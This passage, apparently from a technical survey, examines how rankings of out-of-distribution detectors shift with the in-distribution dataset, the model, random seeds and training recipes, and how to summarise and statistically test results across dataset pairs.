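Fitting a detector on known outliers can also help it detect unknown ones, but not reliably. On ImageNet, fitting all features on four outlier datasets lowered the FPR95 on a fifth from 41.7% to 35.3%, but on CIFAR-100, fitting on five raised it on a sixth from 72.7% to 79.8%. An operator with several sources of outliers can check whether fitting helps by leaving out each source in turn, and should report the error on known and unseen sources separately. The operator can also run an untuned detector alongside the fitted one and flag any input that either detector flags. At the usual thresholds, this could reject up to 10% of ID inputs instead of 5%.

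## Changing the training dataset or the trained model

An enumerated collection forms a grid, with a row for each ID dataset and a column for each outlier dataset. A suite with only one ID dataset covers a single row, however many outlier datasets it includes. If it also uses a single trained network, the results depend on that network as well. Many suites have both limitations, and researchers often test new detectors on one standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Adding outlier datasets to such a suite doesn't test whether the ranking would hold for other training data, or even for the same network trained again.

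### Seventeen ID datasets and one model

In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) changed the ID dataset without training a new network. They used CLIP, a vision-language model that turns images and text into vectors. The cosine of the angle between an image's vector and a phrase's vector measures how well the two match. For each ID dataset, they put every class name into the phrase "a photo of a ..." and compared each image with all the phrases. These detectors are called zero-shot because CLIP needs no training on the ID data. Switching the ID dataset from birds to food changes the test images and the class names but not the network.

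They compared seven detectors:

- MSP and MCM both apply a softmax to the matches and take the highest probability. MSP uses CLIP's own scaling, which exaggerates differences between matches, and MCM uses a much gentler one.
- MaxLogit takes the highest match, and Energy combines all of them.
- GL-MCM adds matches for small patches of the image to MCM.
- The Mahalanobis detector works on the image vectors, using CLIP's own guesses as class labels.
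- NegLabel adds about 10,000 words from WordNet, a large database of English words, that are unlike the ID class names. It flags images that match these words too well. WordNet is the "corpus" in the paper's title.

The study separates changes in the ID data from changes in the benchmark by using two kinds of test. A native test pairs each ID dataset with the outliers that OpenOOD v1.5 assigns to it. A reference-shift test pairs different ID datasets with the same outliers, taken from OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark. A change in ranking between two native tests could come from either the ID data or the outliers, whereas a change between two reference-shift tests can come only from the ID data.

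The table gives the average FPR95 in percent and lists the detectors from the best mean to the worst. The first 13 ID datasets share one set of outliers, while the two CIFAR datasets and MNIST have their own. The seventeenth ID dataset, a collection of textures, is missing because the shared outliers include some of its images.

| ID dataset | Mahalanobis | NegLabel | MaxLogit | GL-MCM | MCM | MSP | Energy |
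|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 96 | 47 | 75 | 51 | 61 | 68 | 97 |
| ImageNet-200 | 84 | 32 | 47 | 27 | 34 | 36 | 95 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 47 | 23 | 77 | 21 |
| Food-101 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 23 | 50 |
| Oxford Pets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 34 | 22 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 27 | 24 | 34 | 22 | 27 | 34 | 95 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0 | 38 | 61 | 88 | 98 | 98 | 22 |
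| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 27 | 20 | 58 | 38 | 52 | 57 | 93 |
| Quickdraw (line drawings) | 0 | 45 | 40 | 96 | 97 | 97 | 16 |
| Clipart | 37 | 37 | 97 | 82 | 85 | 82 | 100 |
| Painting | 90 | 50 | 99 | 83 | 90 | 89 | 99 |
| Sketch | 56 | 42 | 97 | 83 | 88 | 88 | 99 |
| Infograph | 81 | 49 | 100 | 86 | 87 | 90 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17 | 36 | 15 | 18 | 18 | 24 | 70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 39 | 89 | 65 | 68 | 83 | 87 | 78 |
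| MNIST | 0 | 70 | 24 | 32 | 32 | 35 | 33 |
| Mean of all 16 | 34.9 | 36.5 | 51.3 | 52.4 | 55.8 | 63.7 | 68.1 |
| Worst of all 16 | 96 | 89 | 100 | 96 | 98 | 98 | 100 |
| Mean of the first 13 | 38.7 | 29.9 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 58.5 | 67.2 | 69.9 |

The Mahalanobis detector has the best mean but accepts 96% of the outliers on ImageNet-1K. NegLabel has the best worst case but still accepts 89% of the outliers on CIFAR-100 and 70% on MNIST. Every detector accepts more than 80% of the outliers in at least one case.

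The Mahalanobis detector's lead depends on the three in-distribution (ID) datasets that are tested against their own outliers. On the other 13, which share a set of outliers, NegLabel has the highest mean and the highest worst-case score, though that worst-case score is only 50%. NegLabel beats MCM on all 13 of these datasets and loses to it on the other three. Its failures on CIFAR-100 and MNIST may therefore come from the outliers rather than the ID data.

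Changing only the ID data can reverse a ranking. With the same outliers, MaxLogit beats MCM on five ID datasets and loses on eight. However, De la Jara and colleagues did not remove outliers that show ID classes, and they describe the tests as stress tests rather than strict tests of new content. When the ID images are line drawings or satellite images, a detector can also succeed just by recognizing ordinary photographs.

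The Mahalanobis detector's result on ImageNet-1K also needs cautious interpretation. In a second comparison, De la Jara and colleagues fitted the detector on 1,000 images, an average of one per ImageNet-1K class, and got a similar FPR95 of 96.6%. Tajwar and colleagues had already found that this detector performs worse when training data are scarce. If the first comparison also used few images, the small sample may explain the failure more than ImageNet itself does.

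### Level and sharpness

To explain the reversals, De la Jara and colleagues distinguish two signals in the matches $\ell_c$ between an image and the class names. The level is the strength of the best match, and the sharpness is how far the best match exceeds the average:

$$\text{level} = \max_c \ell_c, \qquad \text{sharpness} = \max_c \ell_c - \operatorname{mean}_c \ell_c$$

Suppose one image matches four class names with scores of 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, and another matches them with scores of 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. Both have a sharpness of 0.075, but their levels are 0.30 and 0.20.

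MCM can't tell these two images apart:

1. Adding the same amount to every match multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, which cancels out. The level therefore has no effect.
2. With $K$ classes and a temperature $T$ much larger than the differences between matches, the softmax is nearly linear:

$$\text{MCM} \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{\max_c \ell_c - \operatorname{mean}_c \ell_c}{KT}$$

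3. MCM thus ranks images almost entirely by sharpness. At $T=1$, both images score 0.269.

Energy does nearly the opposite. For small differences between matches, it is approximately

$$\log\sum_c e^{\ell_c} \approx \log K + \operatorname{mean}_c \ell_c + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(\ell)$$

The variance is tiny, so Energy mostly follows the average match.

MCM should do well if ID images and outliers differ mainly in sharpness, meaning how far the best match stands out from the rest. This is the case on ImageNet, where an ID photograph usually has one clear match among the 1,000 names. On CUB-200, the level of the similarity scores separates birds from outliers almost perfectly, so MaxLogit accepts 2% of the outliers, while MCM accepts 23%. On EuroSAT and Quickdraw, even ID images have no clear best match because CLIP's phrases describe photographs, so MCM accepts nearly every outlier.

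The number of classes also matters. When De la Jara and colleagues drew random subsets of ImageNet's classes, MaxLogit fell further behind MCM as the subsets grew. Changing the ID dataset therefore changes at least the images and the number of classes.

They also tested the explanation by restoring the missing signals. Their Complementary Evidence Guard converts a detector's score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among ID images and uses the least familiar one, so an image passes only if it looks ordinary in all three respects. On five native tasks, weighted so that ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST count equally, the guard lowered MCM's FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. Replacing the level and sharpness with random noise raised the FPR95 to 54.1%, so the gain did not come simply from adding more reasons to reject an image. The level, which is the signal MCM lacks, caught 81% of the MCM errors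 that the guard corrected.

The guard is less reliable on individual tasks. In a test with three detectors, nine vision-language models and five tasks, it made 55 of the 135 results worse. De la Jara and colleagues had also developed it on smaller samples of the same five tasks.

### Exceptions to the explanation

De la Jara and colleagues class MaxLogit, Energy and the Mahalanobis detector together as measures of level. But Energy beats MaxLogit by 39 percentage points on EuroSAT and 24 on Quickdraw, and loses by 19 on CUB-200. The definitions above can account for this, because the best match is the average match plus the sharpness:

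$$\max_c \ell_c = \operatorname{mean}_c \ell_c + \big(\max_c \ell_c - \operatorname{mean}_c \ell_c\big)$$

MaxLogit therefore combines what Energy and MCM measure. We expect it usually to fall between the two or beat both, and on all 16 ID datasets it does at least as well as the weaker one. The distinction between the two signals still fits these results, although the grouping of detectors does not.

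The Mahalanobis detector fits the grouping less well. It accepts 0% of outliers on EuroSAT, 37% on Clipart and 39% on CIFAR-100, compared with 61%, 97% and 65% for MaxLogit. On ImageNet-1K, it does worse than MaxLogit. It compares image vectors directly, so it can use differences that no class name describes. De la Jara and colleagues also suggest that it benefits when ID images form compact clusters, which explains these results better than level does.

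On Painting and Infograph, neither level nor sharpness seems to help. All six detectors that don't use WordNet accept at least 81% of the outliers, while NegLabel accepts about half. Saying that both signals are weak on these datasets mostly restates the result. A stronger test would measure how well level and sharpness separate the images for a new ID dataset, then use those measurements to predict the best detector before running the comparison.

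The proposed explanation for NegLabel's results is the coverage of its WordNet words. NegLabel picks nearly the same words for different ID datasets, sharing 89.5–93.0% with those for ImageNet. De la Jara and colleagues conclude that these words suit ImageNet but not CIFAR-100 or MNIST. The table suggests a narrower explanation, that the words mainly need to describe the outliers. NegLabel beats MCM even when the ID data are satellite images or line drawings, as long as the outliers are the ones used for ImageNet.

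### Retraining on the same data

For an ordinary classifier, changing the ID dataset means training a new network, so any difference between two rows of the grid could come partly from chance in training. *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2023) measured how large this effect can be.

They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other random choices in training. Classification accuracy barely changed, with a mean of 92.7% and a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The table shows the results for seven detectors, where the spread is the highest AUROC minus the lowest. LOF, the local outlier factor, compares how densely training points surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours.

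| Detector | SVHN as OOD: mean | Spread | Ranks | CIFAR-100 as OOD: mean | Spread | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.858 | 0.033 | 1–3 | 0.859 | 0.013 | 3 |
| MaxLogit | 0.844 | 0.048 | 1–5 | 0.877 | 0.013 | 2 |
| Energy | 0.843 | 0.048 | 2–6 | 0.878 | 0.013 | 1 |
| LOF, Euclidean | 0.830 | 0.278 | 1–4 | 0.602 | 0.131 | 4–6 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.783 | 0.230 | 4–7 | 0.639 | 0.215 | 4–6 |
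| KNN | 0.768 | 0.500 | 1–7 | 0.643 | 0.241 | 4–7 |
| LOF, cosine | 0.708 | 0.224 | 6–7 | 0.578 | 0.091 | 4–7 |

Training noise is a much bigger problem for some dataset pairs than for others. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, KNN can be the best or the worst detector depending only on the seed, but on CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100, the top three detectors keep the same order in all ten runs.

Other small changes had similar effects. When Szyc and colleagues pooled the CIFAR-10 images and divided them into new training and test sets, the standard deviation of accuracy was again less than 0.3 points, but any of four detectors could come first on SVHN. They also compared three public versions of a ResNet with about 100 layers, whose accuracies ranged from 92.9% to 94.5%. MaxLogit's AUROC on SVHN was 0.890, 0.801 and 0.701 with the three versions. KNN came first with two of them and cosine LOF with the third.

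They trained each version only once, so the choice of random seed could explain some of these differences. MaxLogit's range of 0.189 is about four times its spread over ten seeds, which suggests that the version matters. KNN's range of 0.047 is less than a tenth of its spread over seeds, so it is not evidence that the version matters for KNN.

More outlier images would not have reduced the noise. Szyc and colleagues drew 100 random samples of 10,000 outliers from the same dataset, and no detector's AUROC varied by more than 0.015. They show in the supplement that the detectors' ranks hardly changed either.

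They suggest that retraining preserves the boundaries between classes but rearranges the features within each class. KNN, LOF and the Mahalanobis detector depend on that arrangement, which they must learn from 5,000 images per class in about 2,000 dimensions. MSP, MaxLogit and Energy use only the logits, so they should be more stable. This explanation fits the table above but not the results on text. When BERT, a language model, was trained eight times to classify news articles, MSP had the largest spread (0.357) and the Mahalanobis detector the smallest (0.083).

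Feature-based detectors may also perform unusually poorly on these networks. KNN averages 0.643 on CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100, while OpenOOD v1.5 reports 0.906 for KNN on near-OOD for CIFAR-10, with a smaller ResNet. A spread of 0.5 is possible, but the spread may therefore be smaller for most networks.

Large differences between seeds also occur on ImageNet. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five DenseNet networks with accuracies between 74.25% and 74.46%. The FPR95 of RankFeat, a detector that removes the strongest component of the features, ranged from 46.58% to 84.70% across these networks on the same outliers. Compared with Energy on three of the networks, RankFeat did better on one and worse on two. Fang and colleagues reduced this variation by averaging the logits or features of several networks, but a user must then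 run all of them.

### One architecture trained in 56 ways

Seeds are only one source of differences between networks. Users also choose a training recipe, which sets such things as how to alter the training images and how long to train. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, published in January 2026, the team behind ICONIC-444 compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. They tested 21 detectors on eight sets of outliers in four categories:

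- near-OOD
- far-OOD
- extreme-OOD, which here means MNIST and FashionMNIST
- synthetic images from the unit tests of Bitterwolf and colleagues

Many researchers expect a more accurate classifier to detect outliers better. Up to the standard network's accuracy of 76.2%, the average AUROC did tend to rise with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was −0.08, so greater accuracy no longer helped and may have hurt slightly. Individual recipes differed a lot:

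| Training recipe | ID accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial training | 56.2% | 0.745 |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 0.897 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 0.797 |
| timm A2 | 79.9% | 0.867 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 0.743 |

Adversarial training uses images altered to fool the network, AugMix blends several altered copies of an image, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. The last two are modern recipes from widely used software libraries. The most accurate network, TorchVision 2, detects outliers about as well as one that misclassifies 44% of ID images. The researchers found that aggressive recipes such as CutMix and TorchVision 2 compress the features and narrow the range of the highest logits, so ID images and outliers overlap more.

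Part of the initial rise has a simpler cause, the change in classification accuracy. MSP's average AUROC was 0.907 for ID images the network classified correctly and 0.677 for those it misclassified. The overall AUROC is the average of these two values, weighted by accuracy. If neither value changed, a fall in accuracy from 76% to 56% would lower MSP's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.806. GRAM, which scored 0.897 on both groups, would not be affected.

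The researchers also split the variation in AUROC among its sources:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Outlier category | 34.2% |
| Network and detector combined | 21.1% |
| Network | 9.7% |
| Network, detector and category combined | 8.7% |
| Detector | 7.1% |
| Detector and category combined | 5.3% |
| Network and category combined | 3.4% |
| Remainder | 10.6% |

The outlier category has the largest share, but this share doesn't affect the ranking because it measures how much harder some outliers are for all detectors on average. Only the four rows that involve the detector can affect which detector performs best, and they add up to 42.1%. Half of that comes from how well a detector suits a particular network, a sixth from its average advantage across all networks and categories, and an eighth from how well it suits the outlier category. In this comparison, changing the network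 therefore reordered the detectors more than changing the outlier category did.

The shares depend on the choice of networks, and a narrower range of recipes would probably reduce the network's share. The study also uses only one network per recipe, so its figures for networks include noise from random seeds.

SCALE had the best mean rank over the 56 networks, at 5.15 out of 21, but its results varied widely. SCALE, ASH and ReAct all did best, or nearly so, on the standard ResNet-50, the usual network for developing detectors. GRAM had a slightly worse mean rank, at 6.54, but more consistent results. The researchers recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as GRAM, KNN and RMDS, for networks trained with modern recipes.

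### Separating the dataset from the network

Suppose detector A beats detector B on a network trained on CIFAR-10 but loses to it on one trained on SVHN. Which detector does better may depend on the training dataset, or training with another random seed might have reversed either result. If the networks also have different architectures, that could explain the difference too.

A crossed design can separate these causes. It trains networks with the same set of recipes on every ID dataset, and repeats each combination with several seeds. Here a recipe includes the network's architecture. Let $D_{irs}$ be A's lead over B on ID dataset $i$ with recipe $r$ and seed $s$:

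$$D_{irs} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_r + \gamma_{ir} + \varepsilon_{irs}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average lead, $\alpha_i$ the effect of the ID dataset, $\beta_r$ the effect of the recipe, $\gamma_{ir}$ the extra effect of that particular combination, and $\varepsilon_{irs}$ the noise from the seed. Each layout can separate different terms:

1. With one network per ID dataset, all trained with the same recipe, $\alpha_i$ can't be separated from $\gamma_{ir}$ or the noise.
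2. If the recipe changes along with the ID dataset, $\beta_r$ is mixed in as well.
3. With every recipe on every ID dataset but only one seed, the average effects of datasets and recipes can be estimated, but $\gamma_{ir}$ is still mixed with the noise.
4. With at least two seeds for each combination, all the terms can be estimated.

Training several networks per dataset also makes the estimates more precise. Suppose A's true lead is 0.03 on one ID dataset and −0.03 on another, and the measured lead varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. With one network per dataset, the difference between the two measured leads has a standard error of $0.05\sqrt{2} \approx 0.071$, which is larger than the true difference of 0.06. With ten networks per dataset, the standard error falls to 0.022.

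Every row should also use the same outliers, as far as overlapping classes allow. Otherwise, the measured effect of changing the ID dataset also includes the effect of changing the outliers, as it may for NegLabel on CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

None of the studies above has the full design:

| Study | ID datasets | Models | What remains mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szyc and colleagues, images | 2 | Ten seeds, with a different architecture for each dataset | Dataset and architecture |
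| Fang and colleagues | 2 | Three to ten seeds per architecture, with different architectures for each dataset | Dataset and architecture |
| *One Model, Many Behaviors* | 1 | 56 recipes, one network each | Recipe and seed |
| De la Jara and colleagues | 18 | The same three models for every dataset | Combination effects and noise |

The ICONIC-444 comparison comes closer because it repeats every combination of in-distribution task and network design, but all its in-distribution images come from one camera. The repeated runs by Tajwar and colleagues separate the effects of datasets from those of random seeds, but they can't show whether the result holds for another architecture.

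Even a partly crossed design can show that the best detector depends on the model, as in De la Jara and colleagues' results for 18 ID datasets. They added two other vision-language models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, and reported the results as 13 units, averaging the six styles of the DomainNet collection into one. Among the five detectors that use neither WordNet nor fitted image vectors, the winner changed with the model in 7 of the 13 units. Few of these changes were close, since the winner had a probability above 95% in 33 of the 39 combinations of unit and model.

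The table covers the nine units with exactly the same outliers. Each cell gives MaxLogit's FPR95 in percent, followed by MCM's.

| ID dataset | CLIP | SigLIP2 | PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 | 44.8 / 34.8 | 25.6 / 19.2 | 28.6 / 25.0 |
| CUB-200 | 3.0 / 26.1 | 2.0 / 21.2 | 1.8 / 4.9 |
| Food-101 | 5.2 / 8.6 | 3.8 / 11.1 | 3.6 / 7.0 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.4 / 7.5 | 0.1 / 7.3 | 0.3 / 1.0 |
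| Caltech-101 | 45.5 / 37.5 | 10.9 / 12.5 | 12.4 / 26.7 |
| EuroSAT | 57.2 / 99.6 | 49.1 / 99.7 | 37.2 / 98.9 |
| Textures | 64.5 / 83.4 | 71.5 / 64.6 | 35.0 / 45.6 |
| Pascal VOC | 53.8 / 44.6 | 40.1 / 50.7 | 42.6 / 37.9 |
| DomainNet | 87.6 / 90.3 | 87.8 / 86.1 | 83.6 / 89.4 |

On five of the nine ID datasets, the same detector wins with all three models. MCM wins on ImageNet-200, and MaxLogit wins on birds, food, pets and satellite images. These differences look like real effects of the ID data. On the other four datasets, the winner depends on the model.

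By this formula, the ID dataset accounts for 84% of the variation in MaxLogit's lead, the model for less than 1%, and the combination of the two, together with any noise, for the remaining 16%. Much of the ID dataset's share comes from EuroSAT, where MaxLogit leads by 42 to 62 points. Without EuroSAT, the ID dataset's share falls to 43% and the combination's rises to 57%. The size of a dataset effect therefore depends on which datasets are included, even with a crossed design.

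Frozen models need no further training for this layout, but they provide only one version of each model. Training ordinary classifiers on ten in-distribution datasets, with three recipes and three seeds per recipe, would take 90 runs, compared with ten for a single recipe and seed. This is feasible for small images but requires a lot of compute for ImageNet.

*Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) tested a detector that starts from random values. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation from retraining the classifier was about ten times that from restarting the detector, so extra runs are better used to retrain the classifier. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) crossed five sets of initial weights with three orders of the training data. Both affected accuracy on unfamiliar data by similar amounts, though neither affected ID accuracy.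 That study did not test detectors, but its result suggests that repeated runs should vary the order of the training data as well as the initial weights.

Researchers who can't run a full design can still show how much results differ between the networks they have. Lee and Kang plot each detector's result on every network and highlight the worst result, so readers can see whether a detector with a good average fails on any of the networks.

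## How many pairs are enough and how to combine their results

An enumerated collection can give each detector hundreds of AUROCs. Ranking the detectors requires reducing each one's AUROCs to a single number, and the choice of summary can change which detector ranks first. Many of the pairs share datasets, so it is easy to overestimate how much evidence the collection contains.

### Four summaries, four winners

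Four summaries are common:

- The mean AUROC is the average over all pairs.
- The mean rank is the average of a detector's places, where 1 is the best detector on a pair.
- The number of wins is the number of pairs on which a detector comes first.
- The worst case is a detector's lowest AUROC on any pair.

The scores in this table are invented to show that all four can disagree.

| Invented scores | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C | Detector D |
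|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Pair 2 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Pair 3 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Pair 4 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Pair 5 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Mean AUROC | **0.854** | 0.828 | 0.776 | 0.782 |
| Mean rank | 2.6 | **2.0** | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Wins | 1 | 0 | **3** | 1 |
| Worst case | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.55 | **0.75** |

Detector A has the best mean because of one large lead on pair 4. C wins three pairs by 0.01 each and does badly on the other two. B has the best mean rank without winning any pair. D is the safest choice if any pair could turn up in practice, but its worst-case score comes from one result, and adding pairs can lower that score but not raise it. The best detector can also depend on the summary used in real evaluations. De la Jara and colleagues found that one detector had the best mean over their ID datasets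 and another had the best worst case.

Another weakness of mean ranks is that they depend on which other detectors are in the comparison. In the table, B has a better mean rank than C (2.0 versus 2.2). If we remove A and D and rank the remaining two again, C is ahead (1.4 versus 1.6), although no score has changed. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) objects to significance tests on mean ranks for this reason and recommends tests that use only the results of the two methods being compared.

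The simplest of these is the sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. On the pairs of Tajwar and colleagues, the Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN 12–4. A fair coin would give a split at least that lopsided 7.7% of the time, so the lead isn't significant at the usual 5% level. In the experiments of Dauncey and colleagues with Glow, the gradient detector beat the typicality test 17–3, and the corresponding figure is 0.3%. But the sign test assumes the pairs are independent, and those 20 pairs came from only five datasets.

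### Twenty pairs from five datasets

Each of the five datasets is the ID dataset in four pairs and the outlier dataset in four others. If a detector happens to suit the model trained on one dataset, it scores higher on all four pairs that use that model. The gradient detector's lead in AUROC is between 0.16 and 0.64 on the four pairs with traffic signs (GTSRB) as the ID dataset, and within 0.03 of zero on the four with house numbers (SVHN).

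We can write one detector's lead over another on the pair $i \to j$ as

$$D_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the average lead, $a_i$ the effect of ID dataset $i$, $b_j$ the effect of outlier dataset $j$, and $e_{ij}$ whatever is peculiar to the pair. If the effects of different datasets are independent, and so are the $e_{ij}$, the average over all ordered pairs of $n$ datasets has variance

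$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{D}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(a_i+b_i)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(e_{ij})}{n(n-1)}$$

Only the second term shrinks with the number of pairs. Going from 5 datasets to 20 raises the number of pairs from 20 to 380. This would cut the error by a factor of 4.4 if the pairs were independent, but the part that comes from whole datasets only halves. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives a similar formula for unordered pairs of language models, and attributes 61–85% of the variance in the ranks of its outcomes to the individual models.

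Ignoring the correlation between pairs that share a member makes error bars far too narrow. In simulations in *Nonseparable Dyadic Regression* (2023), such pairs had a moderate correlation of one third. The 95% intervals that treated pairs as independent contained the true value only 42% of the time with 50 members, and 29% with 200. Coverage fell with more members because these intervals shrink much faster than the real error.

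The remedy is to resample whole datasets instead of pairs:

1. Draw $n$ datasets at random from the original $n$, allowing repeats.
2. Form all ordered pairs of the datasets drawn and look up the lead on each. A dataset drawn twice contributes its pairs twice. Leave out any pair of a dataset with itself.
3. Average the leads.
4. Repeat many times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

In the Glow results of Dauncey and colleagues, a draw with traffic signs twice and SVHN, CelebA and CIFAR-10 once each has 18 usable pairs, and the gradient detector leads by 0.187. The lead is 0.025 in a draw with SVHN twice, CelebA, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32 once each, and no traffic signs. Five datasets allow only 3,125 different draws, so we can calculate the interval exactly, using all the draws except the five that contain only one dataset.

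| Method | Average lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the 20 pairs as independent | 0.126 | 0.044 to 0.208 |
| Resampling the five datasets | 0.126 | −0.017 to 0.266 |

The first interval makes the gradient detector look clearly better, while the second just includes zero. Much of the lead comes from the pairs with traffic signs. On the 12 pairs without them, the lead falls to 0.037, and about a third of all draws omit them. The gradient detector is probably still better with Glow, since it is ahead in about 93% of the draws, but five datasets are too few to be sure.

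Even the wider interval is rough, since resampling members in the same simulations raised coverage only to 90–94%, slightly below 95%, with at least 50 members. The treatment of repeats also matters more in small collections. With five datasets, a fifth of the drawn pairs are self-pairs on average, meaning a dataset is paired with itself. *Network Data* (2019), a review of methods for paired data, describes a version that replaces each self-pair with a random result from the original data, and notes that the issue fades as the number of members grows. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) studies this version, the vertex bootstrap, for systems that compare two images. The standard error can also be calculated directly, for example with the formula in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013).

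Some datasets are related, as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are, so counting each one separately overstates the evidence. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a method for classifying data with rare classes, recommends that papers report how many source families their datasets come from, along with the number of datasets. In 282 comparisons that used several versions of the same source, the size of a method's lead was similar within a family, but whether it won varied. Shared sources may therefore distort mean AUROC more than the number of wins.

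New splits of the same datasets don't replace new datasets either. Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, adapted cross-validation to OOD detection. They rotate the ID images between training and testing and keep each outlier class entirely on one side of the split. In the best case, the method's conclusions about which detectors differed significantly matched those of a fuller benchmark almost perfectly (9.86 out of 10). Cross-validation makes the result for a given pair more precise, but it can't show how the detectors would do on datasets outside the collection.

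### From ranks to groups of detectors

A full ranking of many detectors looks more certain than the data justify. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead report the group of detectors that a statistical test can't distinguish from the best one. They compared 22 detectors, using ranks because the raw scores differ greatly in scale between datasets. Their main measure, AUGRC, is based on how many errors a system lets through as it accepts more inputs, so lower is better.

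They explain the procedure with a small example with six detectors on CIFAR-10. The task is to recognise the classifier's mistakes rather than outliers, but the steps are the same.

**Ranking within blocks.** A block is one set of conditions under which every detector was run. The example has 15, from three training methods with five runs each. Ranking the detectors within each block and averaging gives:

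| Detector | What it uses | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| GEN | Spread of the class probabilities | 1.667 |
| Confidence | A confidence score learned in training | 2.200 |
| MSP | Highest class probability | 3.067 |
| CTM | Angle between the features and a class's weights | 3.933 |
| fDBD | Distance to the boundaries between classes | 4.600 |
| Energy | All logits combined | 5.533 |

**The Friedman test.** This test asks whether the mean ranks differ more than they would by chance if all detectors were equally good. For $k$ detectors with mean ranks $\bar{R}_j$ over $N$ blocks, the statistic is

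$$Q = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_j\left(\bar{R}_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

Each bracket measures how far a detector's mean rank lies from the middle rank, which is 3.5 for six detectors. If the detectors were equal, $Q$ would be about $k-1 = 5$. Here it is about 46, and a value at least that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million times. So at least some of the detectors differ, but the test doesn't identify which.

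**Pairwise follow-up tests.** Conover's test divides the difference between two mean ranks by a standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}\;\sqrt{\frac{N(k-1)-Q}{(N-1)(k-1)}}$$

The first factor is the error for purely random ranks. The second reduces it when the blocks largely agree on the order, as they do here. The result is 0.683 × 0.642 ≈ 0.44, and two mean ranks must differ by about twice that, or 0.87, to count as different at the 5% level. (The paper prints only the first factor. That would require a difference of 1.34 and leave fDBD tied with Energy, but the groups it reports match the full formula.)

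The last step finds every group of detectors in which no two differ significantly and to which no other detector can be added. There are five: GEN and Confidence (the leading group), Confidence and MSP, MSP and CTM, CTM and fDBD, and Energy alone. The groups overlap because small differences add up. Confidence doesn't differ significantly from GEN or MSP, but GEN and MSP differ by 1.4, which is too much for them to share a group.

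All 15 blocks in this example use CIFAR-10, so the tiny probability is evidence only about retraining on that dataset. The main analysis covers more datasets but has a milder form of the same problem. Its blocks share ID datasets, and it counts AUGRC and a closely related measure as separate blocks. Three of the four ID datasets also belong to the CIFAR family: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20.

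The main analysis used two kinds of classifier, a convolutional network (VGG-13) trained in three ways and a fine-tuned transformer (ViT). These detectors appeared most often in the leading groups:

| Classifier | Near outliers | Middle distance | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | Energy, MaxLogit, NNGuide | CTM, fDBD, Energy | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide |
| ViT | No single family | KPCA error | pNML, Residual, ViM |

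NNGuide weights the Energy score by the input's similarity to nearby training images. KPCA error and Residual both measure how much of the input's features cannot be reconstructed from a compact description of the training features. pNML estimates how easily the classifier could be refitted to give the input a different label.

The middle group matters because sorting outliers only into near and far hides which detectors do best on it. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and the ViT, eight detectors tie on far outliers under a two-way split. Under a three-way split, KPCA error alone is at the top for the middle group, and Residual and ViM are at the top for far outliers. Pooling dissimilar pairs can therefore make detectors look equal when each is better on some of the pairs.

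A detector can also beat another in most head-to-head comparisons without reaching the leading group. On VGG-13, the Mahalanobis detector with normalized features beat the original version in 93% of comparisons but rarely reached a leading group.

Stricter tests separate the detectors less sharply into these groups. Twenty-two detectors make 231 pairs, and at the 5% level about 12 of these would differ significantly by chance even if all the detectors were equal. Holm's correction guards against this by comparing the smallest of $m$ probabilities with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. With this correction, the average leading group grew from 2.8 detectors to 5.0. The corrected group contained the original one in all 48 combinations of classifier, ID dataset and outlier distance, but was identical to it in only 14. We can therefore trust that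 the detectors listed in the original groups belong near the top, but some unlisted ones may belong there too.

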